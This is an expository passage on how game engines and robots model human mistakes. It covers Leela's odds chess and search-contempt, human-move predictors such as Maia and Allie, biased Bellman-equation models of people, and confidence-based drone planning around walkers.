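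Contempt worked less well when more pieces were missing. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that the network, which had learned from ordinary games, sometimes evaluated positions as though missing bishops were still on the board. The developers then trained networks for odds chess. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training games in which Leela, a knight down, played against an engine that imitated strong human players. The resulting network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 in an unofficial knight-odds match against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

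The two sides never swapped colours in these training games. Kolby Mcgowan, one of the developers, explains in Kaufman's forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that this teaches the network odds play for one colour and human play for the other, so the search can look for moves that people tend to miss. The developers had built a human model into the network by choosing this training opponent, much as the designers of the Overcooked agents did by choosing their partners.

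### Keeping the imagined opponent fallible

Even with these networks, letting Leela's standard search examine more positions, or *nodes*, improved its odds play only up to a point. Beyond that, the engine began to play as it would in ordinary chess and got worse results. Joshi reports that the developers therefore capped the search at about 800 nodes per move for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds.

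This happens because Leela's search models the opponent as a copy of itself. Suppose Leela can set a trap to which the opponent has three replies. An obvious capture loses (+1 for Leela), a retreat draws (0), and a quiet move wins (−1). After ten visits, the search might have tried the capture six times, the retreat three times and the quiet move once, because the quiet move looks unpromising at first. The trap's value is the average of these results, which is 0.5. After thousands of visits, the search has found that the quiet move wins and tries it almost every time, so the average falls towards −1. The trap now looks no better than any other losing move, although a person is as likely to fall for it as before.

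Joshi's method, *search-contempt*, stops the opponent from improving in this way. On Leela's own turns, nothing changes. On the opponent's turns, the search runs as usual until it has visited the position a set number of times, N_scl, and then freezes the distribution of visits. From then on, it picks the opponent's replies at random with these probabilities:

P(a) = (visits to a when the search froze) / N_scl

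With N_scl set to ten, the opponent in the example keeps capturing 60% of the time, however long the search runs. The search uses the extra nodes to find Leela's best play after each reply. If N_scl is infinite, the method becomes standard search.

Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against the same fixed opponent:

| Nodes searched per move | Wins with standard search | Wins with search-contempt |
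|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

Giving the engine 25 times as much computing made it worse with standard search but much better with search-contempt. Joshi also reports that search-contempt added about 150 Elo points to the odds bots' ratings against people online.

The preprint omits the fixed opponent's identity and the number of games. If there were only 100 games per setting, the standard search's fall from 35% to 25% could easily be chance, though the gap between 25% and 82% couldn't. The developers had earlier decided to cap the search, which is separate evidence that the fall is real.

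Like β in the Boltzmann model, N_scl sets how well the other player chooses, and play becomes optimal as it goes to infinity. But the Boltzmann model treats mistakes of the same size as equally likely, while search-contempt makes a serious mistake likely if the right reply is hard to see at a glance. This is a more plausible account of why a good chess player blunders. It still relies on the network's initial estimates being similar to a person's first impressions, which is one reason to train the network on games against human-like opponents.

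### The price of expecting mistakes

A program that plays for mistakes gives up the minimax guarantee. In odds chess, this does no harm at first, because the guaranteed result is a loss, but in a level game it can make the result much worse. When Joshi had the engine play itself at ordinary chess with N_scl set to 5, it passed over a move that kept the game level and chose one that led to the position the network had misjudged as level. As N_scl fell, both sides made more moves of this kind and drew fewer games.

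Leela's developers have had to manage the same risk, since an odds game that goes well for the engine eventually becomes level. Mcgowan writes that they now divide the search between the frozen distribution and an ordinary search, which catches most of the blunders caused by a low N_scl. They also have the engine search more nodes once its position is no longer lost. He says the engine still stops setting traps if it searches long enough, and the team wants to improve this.

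A fixed assumption about the opponent's strength can also make an engine too cautious against weaker players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) explains that the engine assumes an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. If the opening goes badly, it therefore often repeats moves for a draw. This gives away half a point against a weaker player, who would probably have made mistakes later.

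### Results against strong players

Leela has played several matches and events against strong players since the start of 2025. The Benjamin result below comes from VnExpress's *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. The two results against Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, come from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), and the 2026 result comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

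| Date | Opponent | Leela's handicap | Opponent's time | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
| Spring 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem, rated up to 2463 | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
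| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

Of the grandmasters and international masters in the 2026 challenge, only Xiong finished ahead at that time limit, and he lost more games than he won on his first day. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by a strong engine, and some players lost with an accuracy of 90% or more.

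The developers estimate that at rook odds, moving from blitz to a classical time limit is worth about 600 Elo points to a strong human player. The figure is rough because it comes from two different groups of opponents, but it suggests that an error model has to account for how long a person has to think. A model tuned to someone with three minutes on the clock will predict too many mistakes when the same person has ninety.

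These results don't show how much of Leela's success comes from modelling human error, because the networks, search and hardware also changed over the same period. Kaufman also points out that some of the style has nothing to do with human weakness. A player who is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because being down 8 points of material to 9 is better than being down 4 to 5. Still, in the developers' tests, the odds bots were far better than any normal engine at playing without a piece against programs that imitate people. Kaufman thinks their advantage is probably smaller against traditional engines, as one would expect if part of it depends on the kinds of mistakes humans make.

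### Predicting the move a person will play

The human-like programs in these experiments come from a line of research that began with Maia in 2020. Maia is a set of neural networks trained to predict the next move in human games, with a separate network for each of nine rating levels. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) ran Maia without search to keep its play human-like. Engines that play to win, by contrast, look for good moves whether or not a person would find them.

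*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model called Allie, which was trained on 91 million online games and predicts each move from the moves so far and both players' ratings. On 884,049 test positions, Allie predicted the human move 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for Maia and 53.7% for GPT-3.5, a general language model not built for chess.

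Allie also predicts how long a person would think about a move, and one version searches longer in positions where people would think longer. In 7,483 games against 2,412 people rated from 1000 to 2600, this version's playing strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 Elo points. An engine can therefore play at roughly a person's level even if it mispredicts more than four in ten of that person's moves.

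Maia-2 later replaced the separate networks with a single one. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), it takes both players' ratings as input, sorted into 11 groups. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-2's successor, Maia-3, the most accurate predictor of human moves to date. *Chessformer* (2026), which introduced Maia-3, evaluates it on the same positions that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues used for Allie. Go has a similar model, which predicts human moves for a given playing strength and historical period.

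No model could predict human moves with 100% accuracy, because people in the same position play different moves. If 60% of players castle and 40% push a pawn, the best possible predictor is right 60% of the time. Two models that both rank castling first get the same accuracy score, even if one gives the pawn move a 40% chance and the other gives it none. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the measure for missing this natural variation. The difference matters for a program that plans around people, because the second model would rule out something they do 40% of the time.

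The Allie test also left out the first five moves of each game and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Both exclusions were reasonable, but the second removed some of the moves where people are furthest from optimal play.

Predicting a particular person is harder than predicting a typical player at the same level. According to *Matilda*, adjusting Maia to one player improved its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but required at least 5,000 of that player's games. With about 1,000 games, the unadjusted model was often better. A 2026 method, Maia4All, needs only about 20 games because it starts from similar players it has already modeled.

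### A strong engine with weaker teammates

Chess becomes a shared task when two players make decisions for the same side. Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated this by pairing two programs against Stockfish, a strong engine. One teammate was a Maia network at a strong amateur level, and the other was a Leela network of similar strength. The team played any move they agreed on, and a "manager" chose between their suggestions when they disagreed. The team scored 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw.

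| Who chose the moves | Average score over 1,000 games |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Team, with a Stockfish manager searching one step deep | 0.478 |
| Team, with the best Stockfish manager | 0.501 |
| Team, with a manager trained on the team's own results | 0.544 |
| Team, with a manager that could simulate all the players | 0.799 |

The Stockfish manager gained little from searching more deeply. At its deepest setting, it would have scored 0.942 playing by itself, but it evaluated each suggestion as though it would also play the rest of the game. It might approve a sharp attack that needed eight precise moves, then rely on teammates who couldn't find them. The AI in Carroll and colleagues' shared game tree made the same mistake when it relied on its partner to take the best branch.

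The trained manager outscored the expert despite having much less chess knowledge. It received only the position, without the suggested moves, and learned from how games turned out when these two teammates played on.

The trained manager lost its advantage when the teammates were less equal. With a somewhat stronger Leela network and a stronger opponent, the Stockfish manager did better than the trained one. When the gap between the teammates was larger still, neither manager improved on Leela playing alone. A manager with exact models of everyone could do far better (last row of the table), but it also simulated the opponent, which no real team could do. The teammates were all programs, so the results are little evidence of how a human partner would respond to such a manager.

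### Strategies that self-play never met

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), reported a serious gap in what KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, had learned from self-play. They trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker didn't play good Go, but it steered the game towards a large ring of KataGo's stones, and KataGo failed to recognise that the ring was in danger until it was too late to save it. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

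KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but self-play does little to encourage strategies that a sound player would easily defeat. In 2024, several of the same researchers tested three defences against the attack: training on positions from it, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Joshi suggests that search-contempt could make self-play more robust, because it steers games toward positions that the network misjudges, but he hasn't tested this against an attacker.

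## Modelling the systematic ways people depart from optimal choice

Leela can set traps because many players miss the same moves. The Boltzmann model can't represent a mistake that most people share. Whatever β is, the best action is at least as likely as any worse one. If most people choose something worse, the closest the model can get is β = 0, where every option is equally likely. It also treats errors as random, which implies that they will average out as the robot collects more evidence.

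Suppose a man is using a joystick to steer a robot arm towards the right-hand of two cups. He misjudges how far the arm drifts after each push, so 60% of his pushes point towards the left-hand cup. The robot assumes that 70% of a person's pushes point towards the cup they want.

| Pushes the robot has seen | Belief that he wants the left-hand cup |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 20 | 97% |
| 50 | 99.98% |

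The longer the robot watches him, the more probability it assigns to the wrong cup, so its estimate would be more accurate if it ignored him and stayed at 50%.

### Changing one term at a time

In the interview Lex Fridman Podcast's *Anca Dragan*, the Berkeley roboticist says that models with random noise are good enough for some tasks but fail on others, such as controlling a complicated robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. She suggests treating people as fairly rational, but under different assumptions from the robot's. Her approach is to take the *Bellman equation*, which defines optimal choice, and "just break it in all sorts of ways":

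V(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of situation s, the most reward anyone could expect to collect from there on. The maximum is over the available actions, a, and the sum is over every possible next situation, s′. P is the *transition function*, the probability that the action leads to s′, and r is the immediate reward. The *discount factor* γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

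| Part of the equation | An optimal chooser | A real person |
|---|---|---|
| The state, s | Knows the true situation | Has to estimate it |
| The maximum | Always takes the best action | Takes better actions more often, as in the Boltzmann model |
| The transition function, P | Knows what each action leads to | May have false beliefs about physics, luck or other people |
| The reward, r | Knows what each outcome is worth to her | May feel losses more than gains, or still be finding out what she likes |
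| The plus sign | Adds up rewards over time | May judge an experience by its most intense moment |
| The discount factor, γ | Looks far ahead | May consider only the next few steps |

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) turned most of these changes into formulas with one adjustable number each. For example, people often overestimate their control over chance events, so the formula for this bias raises every transition probability to the power n and rescales the results to add up to one. If an action works 80% of the time, a person with n = 2 plans as though it worked 94% of the time.

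The robot's choice of which term to change matters because the same action can call for different help. Suppose a woman is clearing a table, and each trip to the kitchen costs her 1 point. She can make two safe trips, worth −2, or carry everything at once with a 10% chance of breaking plates worth 20 points, for an expected value of −3. She carries everything at once. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model treats this as a slip that happens 27% of the time. But she may believe that the chance of dropping the plates is only 2%, which would make the single trip worth −1.4, or she may value the plates at only 5 points, which would make it worth −1.5. A helpful robot would offer to take some plates if she has misjudged the risk, but it would have no mistake to correct if she cares little about the plates.

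### False beliefs about physics

People steering an unfamiliar machine often have the right goal but the wrong idea of how the machine moves. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for working out what physics a person seems to assume. It replaces the real transition function with the person's own, T, and assumes she acts almost optimally according to T:

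Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The second line is a smoothed version of the maximum, and the third is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1.

The robot has to learn T from the person's actions, because watching how the machine moves would only teach it the real physics. She performs several tasks whose goals the robot already knows. The robot starts with a guess at T and, for each task, an estimate of Q. It then adjusts both to make her actions as probable as possible, while keeping Q consistent with T through the first equation. Reddy and colleagues call this *inverse soft Q-learning*. It reverses the usual inference, in which the robot knows the physics and works out the reward.

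The robot needs data from more than one task. If it has only seen her fly towards a single target, it can explain everything she did by supposing she thinks any button takes her straight there. Data from several targets rules out this explanation. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T to movements that some real action could produce, which made the estimates more accurate when the simulated user's beliefs were close to the truth.

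Once the robot has T, it can help without knowing the goal. It works out where she expects her action to take the machine, and then finds the real action that will take it there:

a_R = argmin D(T(s′ | s, a_H), P(s′ | s, a))

Here a_H is her command, and D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose gravity adds 2 metres per second to a lander's falling speed at each step, but she thinks it adds 1. She fires enough thrust to cancel 1, expecting the speed to stay steady. The robot fires enough to cancel 2, so the speed stays steady, as she intended.

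The researchers tested the method with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must land a spacecraft gently between two flags. The flags could be at any of nine sites, and players controlled a main engine and two side thrusters. Without help, people crashed often and played as though gravity were weaker than it was. Their actions best fit a version of the game with slower physics than the real one. With the robot correcting their commands, they succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often.

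Their answers to a questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest that they had known what to do all along.

| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

Reddy and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the learned physics is accurate, because nobody can observe a player's beliefs directly. A simpler explanation is that the corrections slowed the craft. They reduced its average speed by 30%, and players switched between thrusters 84 times a minute instead of 18. A slower craft should be easier to land even for someone with perfect beliefs and ordinary reflexes. The study compared the method only with no help, so its results can't separate the two explanations. Reddy and colleagues also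 note that people might know the true physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

The same idea can improve inferences about goals. In a simulated maze, a robot had to infer a user's reward function from her movements when she had false beliefs about the maze's physics. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed because it assumed that she knew the real physics. When the robot first learned her beliefs from tasks with known goals, it inferred the reward accurately. It did much worse when it tried to learn her beliefs and reward at the same time, without the known goals.

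It is practical to collect this data from someone who operates the same wheelchair arm every day, but a car can't ask a stranger to perform practice manoeuvres. The method also assumes that the user's beliefs don't change. If a pilot gets better at judging gravity and fires the right amount of thrust, a robot with an old estimate will add more and spoil the landing. In the continuous tasks, the learned physics had at most seven adjustable numbers, so the method may not extend easily to machines that people can misunderstand in more complicated ways.

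### Short horizons

A person may know exactly what each action does and still choose badly because she doesn't look far enough ahead. A *myopic* human model represents this by lowering the discount factor γ or by counting only the rewards of the next few steps.

Dragan describes how Bestick and colleagues (2016) used it to plan handovers. A robot holds out an object, and a person takes it and puts it down somewhere else. Both want her to be comfortable, but she chooses her grip by how it feels at the moment she takes the object. The robot chooses how to present the object with that in mind:

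u_H*(u_R) = argmax r(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = argmax R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

The small r is her comfort at the handover, and the large R also includes her comfort when she puts the object down. This resembles the leader–follower model of driving, except that here the leader and follower share a reward, and the follower looks only one step ahead.

Suppose the object is a mug that she will put on a high shelf. The numbers are points of discomfort.

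| How the robot holds the mug | Her grip | Taking it | Shelving it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the body | Handle | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| By the body | Rim | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| By the handle | Rim | 3 | 2 | 5 |

If the robot holds the mug by its body, the person takes the handle because that is easier, and then has to twist her arm at the shelf. If the robot's fingers cover the handle, she takes the rim, which is better overall. A robot that assumes optimal choice predicts that she will take the rim either way, so it has no reason to prefer one grip over the other. The myopic model predicts that she will take the handle if it is free, which gives the robot a reason to cover it. In this example, covering the handle does not leave her worse off even if she does plan ahead.

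The robot needs a model of what is comfortable for her, and it has to know what she will do with the object. If she wants to drink from the mug instead of shelving it, a robot that covers the handle blocks the grip she needs.

Even with a low γ, the model predicts that a person's preference between two future rewards won't change as the rewards get closer. Real people's preferences often do change. *Hyperbolic discounting* represents this by making value fall steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones, for example by dividing a reward by 1 plus the delay in hours. Suppose pizza gives 10 points at dinner, and salad gives 15 points an hour later. At dinner, the pizza is worth 10 and the salad 7.5. Ten hours earlier, they were worth 0.91 and 1.25. She asks the kitchen robot for salad in the morning but chooses pizza at dinner. The model explains both choices with one reward function,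 but it doesn't determine which choice the robot should follow.

People's foresight also varies with the person and the problem. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat the amount of thinking as another hidden quantity to infer. Their model imagines a person running a step-by-step planning method and stopping after k steps, where k is her *budget*. A robot can keep a joint belief over goals and budgets:

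b′(θ, k) ∝ b(θ, k) · P(a | s, θ, k)

For example, suppose a woman in a maze avoids a dead end she could detect by looking two steps ahead, but walks into one she could detect only by looking five steps ahead. She probably has a planning budget of two to four steps ahead. The Boltzmann model would treat both dead ends alike if they wasted the same amount of time. The budget model predicts that she will walk into dead ends like the second again, but seldom into ones like the first.

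Jacob and colleagues tested budget models on inferring destinations from routes, interpreting what speakers meant, and predicting human chess moves. The models matched or outperformed Boltzmann models, and the inferred budgets were related to skill and task difficulty. To use such a model, a robot needs to see several of a person's decisions, including some that people with different budgets would make differently. It also needs a planning method that, when stopped early, makes roughly the same mistakes people do. Someone who follows a habit, such as always keeping a hand on the left-hand wall, may have no meaningful budget.

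### Choices between risks

Even when people know the odds, they systematically fail to maximize expected reward. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) give the example of choosing between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. People tend to take the $100, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. The researchers gave robots a model of humans based on *cumulative prospect theory*, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 revision of their prospect theory. This model changes both the rewards and the probabilities in the Bellman equation.

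The *value function* describes how good or bad an outcome feels:

v(R) = R^α for gains, and −λ · (−R)^η for losses

When α and η are below 1, each extra point matters less than the one before. When λ is above 1, losses weigh more than gains. The *weighting function* describes how likely an outcome feels:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

When c is below 1, a person treats small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The theory allows a different c for losses. When an option has several outcomes, the theory weights each one by how much it adds to a cumulative probability. The robot adds up the weighted values for each option and uses these totals in place of expected reward in the Boltzmann rule.

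Tversky and Kahneman estimated typical values of α = 0.88 and c = 0.61 for gains. With these values, an 80% chance is weighted as if it were 61%. The $130 gamble then has a subjective value of 44.0, compared with 57.5 for the certain $100, so the model predicts that people will choose the certain $100.

In Kwon and colleagues' main task, a person and a robot arm stack five cups into a tower. They can build a stable tower, which never falls and earns 20 points, or an unstable one, which takes less work and earns 105 points if it stands but falls 80% of the time. The unstable tower earns 21 points on average, so it is the slightly better choice.

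Prospect theory's value function makes 105 points feel less than 5.25 times as good as 20, which favours the stable tower. But its weighting function makes a 20% chance feel like 26%, which favours the unstable one. With Tversky and Kahneman's typical values, the unstable tower is worth 15.7 and the stable tower 14.0. If α is 0.7 instead, 20 points feel like 8.1 and 105 feel like 26.0, so the unstable tower is worth 0.26 × 26.0, or 6.8. With β = 1, the model then predicts that people will build the stable tower 80% of the time.

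That is close to what people did. Kwon and colleagues report that 84% of online participants chose the stable tower, and people in the laboratory chose it in 75% of trials. The Boltzmann model can't assign the stable tower a probability above 50%, because it is the worse option. A Stanford AI Lab post on the study also describes this limitation. Prospect theory can fit the result, but the robot first needs data on people's choices, because the theory's textbook parameter values predict the wrong tower.

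The researchers used the cups to test whether better predictions improve teamwork. After ten practice rounds, ten people each built a tower once with a robot that used the Boltzmann model and once with a robot that used prospect theory. The Boltzmann robot predicted that the person would build the unstable tower and often reached for a cup that the person wanted. With the prospect-theory robot, teams finished significantly faster and the arm travelled a significantly shorter distance. Participants also rated that robot as more efficient and tended to prefer it overall, although the preference was not statistically significant (p < .07).

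This is good evidence that predicting the common choice helps, but weaker evidence for prospect theory. A robot that simply remembered which tower people had built during practice could probably have done as well. The theory would be more useful if it predicted choices the robot hadn't seen.

Kwon and colleagues' driving study doesn't settle this either. Thirty people imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would be fined $500, and if they stopped, they would pay a late penalty. The light turned red either 95% or 5% of the time. The researchers also varied whether people knew the odds and whether they had eight seconds or unlimited time to decide. Most people stopped in every condition, even when the chance of a red light was 5% and accelerating was better on average. Both models fitted the choices about equally well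 when stopping was optimal, but prospect theory fitted them significantly better when it wasn't.

The drivers may not have been biased, though. Someone who dislikes running red lights for reasons other than the fine would also stop, and her choice would be optimal under her own reward function. The drivers were answering a questionnaire, with no money or safety at stake. The researchers also apparently fitted and scored both models on the same choices, which favours a model with more adjustable parameters.

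A smaller experiment avoided this last problem. Seventeen people played two maze games with uncertain rewards, and the researchers fitted each person's model to one game and tested it on the other. Prospect theory predicted choices in the second game significantly better. Twelve people gave up 2 certain points for a 5% chance of 25, while fifteen preferred a safe 0.9 points to a route that usually earned 1.6 but had a 5% chance of losing 8.4. Prospect theory can explain both the seemingly reckless choice and the cautious one, because a 5% chance feels larger than it is whether the outcome is good or bad.

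To use the theory, a robot must know the reward and probability of every outcome, which is realistic for a tower it has built many times but not for most traffic. The extra parameters also make it easier to overfit when data is scarce. The benefit is limited to close decisions. When one option in the driving study was clearly better, people chose it 93% of the time.

### How far people reason about each other

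When two people interact, each one's transition function depends on what the other will do. A driver may know how her car handles and still choose badly because she mispredicts the other car. The level-k model assumes this kind of error, since each player acts as if the other reasons one level below them.

Suppose an autonomous car is joining a motorway just ahead of a woman driving in the nearest lane. Each can go or give way. If one goes and the other gives way, the one that goes gets 4 points and the other gets 2. If both give way, they hesitate and get 1 point each. If both go, they nearly collide and get −20 each.

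| Level | What the driver expects of the car | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because she ignores it | Keeps her speed |
| 1 | A level-0 car, which merges without looking | Slows down (2 is better than −20) |
| 2 | A level-1 car, which waits because it expects her to keep her speed | Keeps her speed (4 is better than 1) |

A driver who thinks further ahead isn't necessarily more likely to yield. In this example, drivers at levels 1 and 3 slow down, while those at levels 0 and 2 keep their speed and so look the same to the car. If the car considers only levels 0, 1 and 2, it should merge ahead only when it is more than 88% sure that the driver is at level 1.

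*Quantal response equilibrium*, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, changes a different part of the equation. Both players choose noisily by the Boltzmann rule, but each has accurate expectations about the other, including how noisy the other is:

P_H(a) ∝ exp(β · E[U_H(a, a_R)]), where a_R follows P_R

P_R(a) ∝ exp(β · E[U_R(a_H, a)]), where a_H follows P_H

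Each line depends on the other, so the robot has to find a pair of probabilities that satisfies both. In the merging example, if both players behave alike and q is the probability of going first, the condition is q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(3 − 25q))). Then q is 50% when β is 0, 36% when β is 0.1 and 18% when β is 1, and it approaches 12% as β grows. Drivers who are prone to mistakes go first more often in this example, but each knows this about the other, which makes going first less attractive and partly offsets the effect.

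The two models suit different situations. Quantal response assumes that people predict each other correctly on average, which is more plausible for commuters who meet at the same junction every morning than for strangers. It also involves some of the difficulty of solving the full game. Level-k avoids that calculation, but its predictions depend on how level 0 is defined. If level-0 drivers slowed down whenever they saw another car, every entry in the last column of the table would reverse.

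*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, September 2026) applies the level-k idea to machines that a person and a robot control together. In one of its two simulations, a person pushes the end of a two-jointed arm while the robot drives the joints, with the shared goal of moving the arm to a certain position.

Before the interaction, a computer builds up the levels. It starts with a person who controls the arm as though the robot weren't there, finds the robot's best response, then the person's best response to that robot, and so on until it has five human policies. During the interaction, the robot predicts how the arm would have moved under each policy and compares the predictions with what happened. It adds up each policy's errors, E, and converts them into a belief:

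b(k) ∝ exp(−β · E(k))

It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over the whole belief. In the other simulation, a standard test problem with a nonlinear system, this robot accumulated a cost of 112, compared with 155 for a robot that averaged its stored responses and 188 for one that responded only to the most likely level. The improvement came from the robot using far less effort, while the simulated person had to work slightly harder.

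These results support planning with the whole belief, but they don't show that the level-k model helps, because all three robots used it and Ascencio Trejo and colleagues didn't compare them with a robot that assumed optimal play. The cost comparison also came from a single starting position. The simulated people followed mixtures of the same five policies that the robot was considering, yet in the arm task the robot was slow to identify which policies a person was using. When a person used the third policy 83% of the time, the robot ranked it first after a minute but gave it a probability of only 36%.

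The method needs an accurate model of the machine and a shared goal that the robot already knows. If a person's behaviour matches none of the listed policies, the robot still assigns probabilities to those policies, because the probabilities must add up to one. The researchers included a way to forget old evidence in case people's behaviour changes, but they turned it off in both simulations, so they didn't test how well it works.

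### What a correct model of the bias is worth

Chan and colleagues found that biased people can be easier for a robot to understand than optimal ones, if the robot knows the bias. An optimal person who prefers tea to coffee picks tea every time, whether she cares a little or a lot. A person who chooses noisily and cares only a little sometimes picks coffee, so the robot can infer how strong her preference is from how often she does.

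Similarly, in their driving example, an optimal driver merges into the next lane and stays there whether or not she likes to go fast, so the car can't learn her preferred speed by watching her. A short-sighted driver does the same if she doesn't mind going slowly, but if she likes speed, she starts to pass on the right for a brief gain, and the car can infer her preference from that mistake.

To test this more broadly, Chan and colleagues simulated people with different biases in 20 small, randomly generated decision problems. Each simulated person had one of 64 possible reward functions, which a robot that knew the person's exact bias inferred from up to 30 actions. At the most informative strength of each bias, the robot learned more from a biased person than from an optimal one, except when the bias was based on prospect theory. At other strengths, especially extreme ones, many biases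 made inference worse.

A robot that wrongly treats biased people as merely noisy can do much worse. In some of the simulations, its conclusions were less accurate than its prior, as with the man and the joystick. A robot that knew the type of bias did better than the noisy model, even when it was wrong about how strong the bias was. This is encouraging, because a robot is more likely to know that people tend to be short-sighted than exactly how many steps ahead a particular person looks.

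But each simulated person had only one bias, and the robot never had to work out which. A real person clearing a table may underestimate the chance of dropping the plates, dislike walking and be in a hurry, all at once. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so nobody can check for certain whether a robot has inferred it correctly.

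## Noticing during operation that the human model is wrong

A robot whose designers chose the wrong bias, or left a goal off its list, can still detect that people keep doing things it predicted were unlikely. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses the Boltzmann model's β for this and calls it *model confidence*. β is high when the robot's model explains a person's recent movements well and low when it doesn't, whatever the reason. The formula stays the same, but the robot estimates β while it works instead of using a value an engineer chose.

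### One surprising step

Suppose the robot watching the walker knows only about exit A, on the left. It considers two values of β, 5 and 0.2, and starts out 99% sure that β = 5. She then steps right. That step has a probability of 0.000045 if β = 5 and 0.27 if β = 0.2, so it is about 6,000 times more likely under the lower value. After updating by Bayes' rule, the robot is 98% sure that β = 0.2.

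If the step values differ by the same amounts as before, the robot's prediction for her next step changes from 99% left to 41% left, 32% straight ahead and 26% right. Its predictions for later steps are more spread out. The table shows how far to one side the robot predicts she will be after three more steps, measured from where she is standing when it makes the prediction.

| | 3 left | 2 left | 1 left | Neither | 1 right | 2 right | 3 right |
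|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she steps right | 97% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| After she steps right | 8% | 16% | 26% | 25% | 17% | 7% | 2% |

If the robot enters only positions where the chance of meeting her is 1% or less, it could use five of the seven positions before the step but none afterwards. It then has to wait or go around her, although nobody programmed it to keep its distance from unpredictable people.

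An unexpected step may only mean that the robot had the wrong goal in mind, so it should estimate the goal and β together:

b′(θ, β) ∝ b(θ, β) · P(u_H | x, θ, β)

Suppose the robot knows about both exits and considers them equally likely. When she steps right, as someone heading for exit B would, the robot becomes 99.7% sure that she is heading for B and stays 99% sure that β = 5. If she then steps left, neither exit explains both steps, so the robot again gives each exit a 50% probability and becomes 96% sure that β = 0.2.

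Fisac and colleagues' robot considers about ten values of β. Between observations, it moves its belief slightly back towards an even spread across those values. This makes old evidence count for less, which is useful because someone who has walked predictably for a minute may stop to look for her keys.

### A drone and a coffee spill

Fisac and colleagues tried this with a small four-rotor drone that has to cross a room while a person walks through it. The drone assumes she takes the most direct route to a goal it knows. The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three situations. They then replayed each walk three times while a simulated drone crossed the room. The drone inferred β in the first run, and used a fixed β of 10 in the second and 0.05 in the third.

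| Situation | Closest distance to the person | Drone's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| She walks straight to a known goal | Similar for all three drones | Similar for all three |
| She avoids a coffee spill the drone doesn't know about | The inferring drone stayed further away | The inferring drone was faster than both others |
| She visits two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | The inferring drone was several seconds faster |

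In the spill test, the drone with β = 0.05 also came closer to people than the inferring drone did, although it should have been more cautious, possibly because its predictions were too spread out. The room was 3.66 metres square, and the drone had to stay out of a 30-centimetre square around the person. If the drone's model makes the person equally likely to be anywhere in the room, any particular 30-centimetre square has only a 0.7% chance of containing them. That is below the 1% limit that Fisac and colleagues used, at least before allowing for the drone's steering error. A low β therefore makes a robot keep its distance only if the probability isn't spread so thinly that it falls below the limit everywhere.

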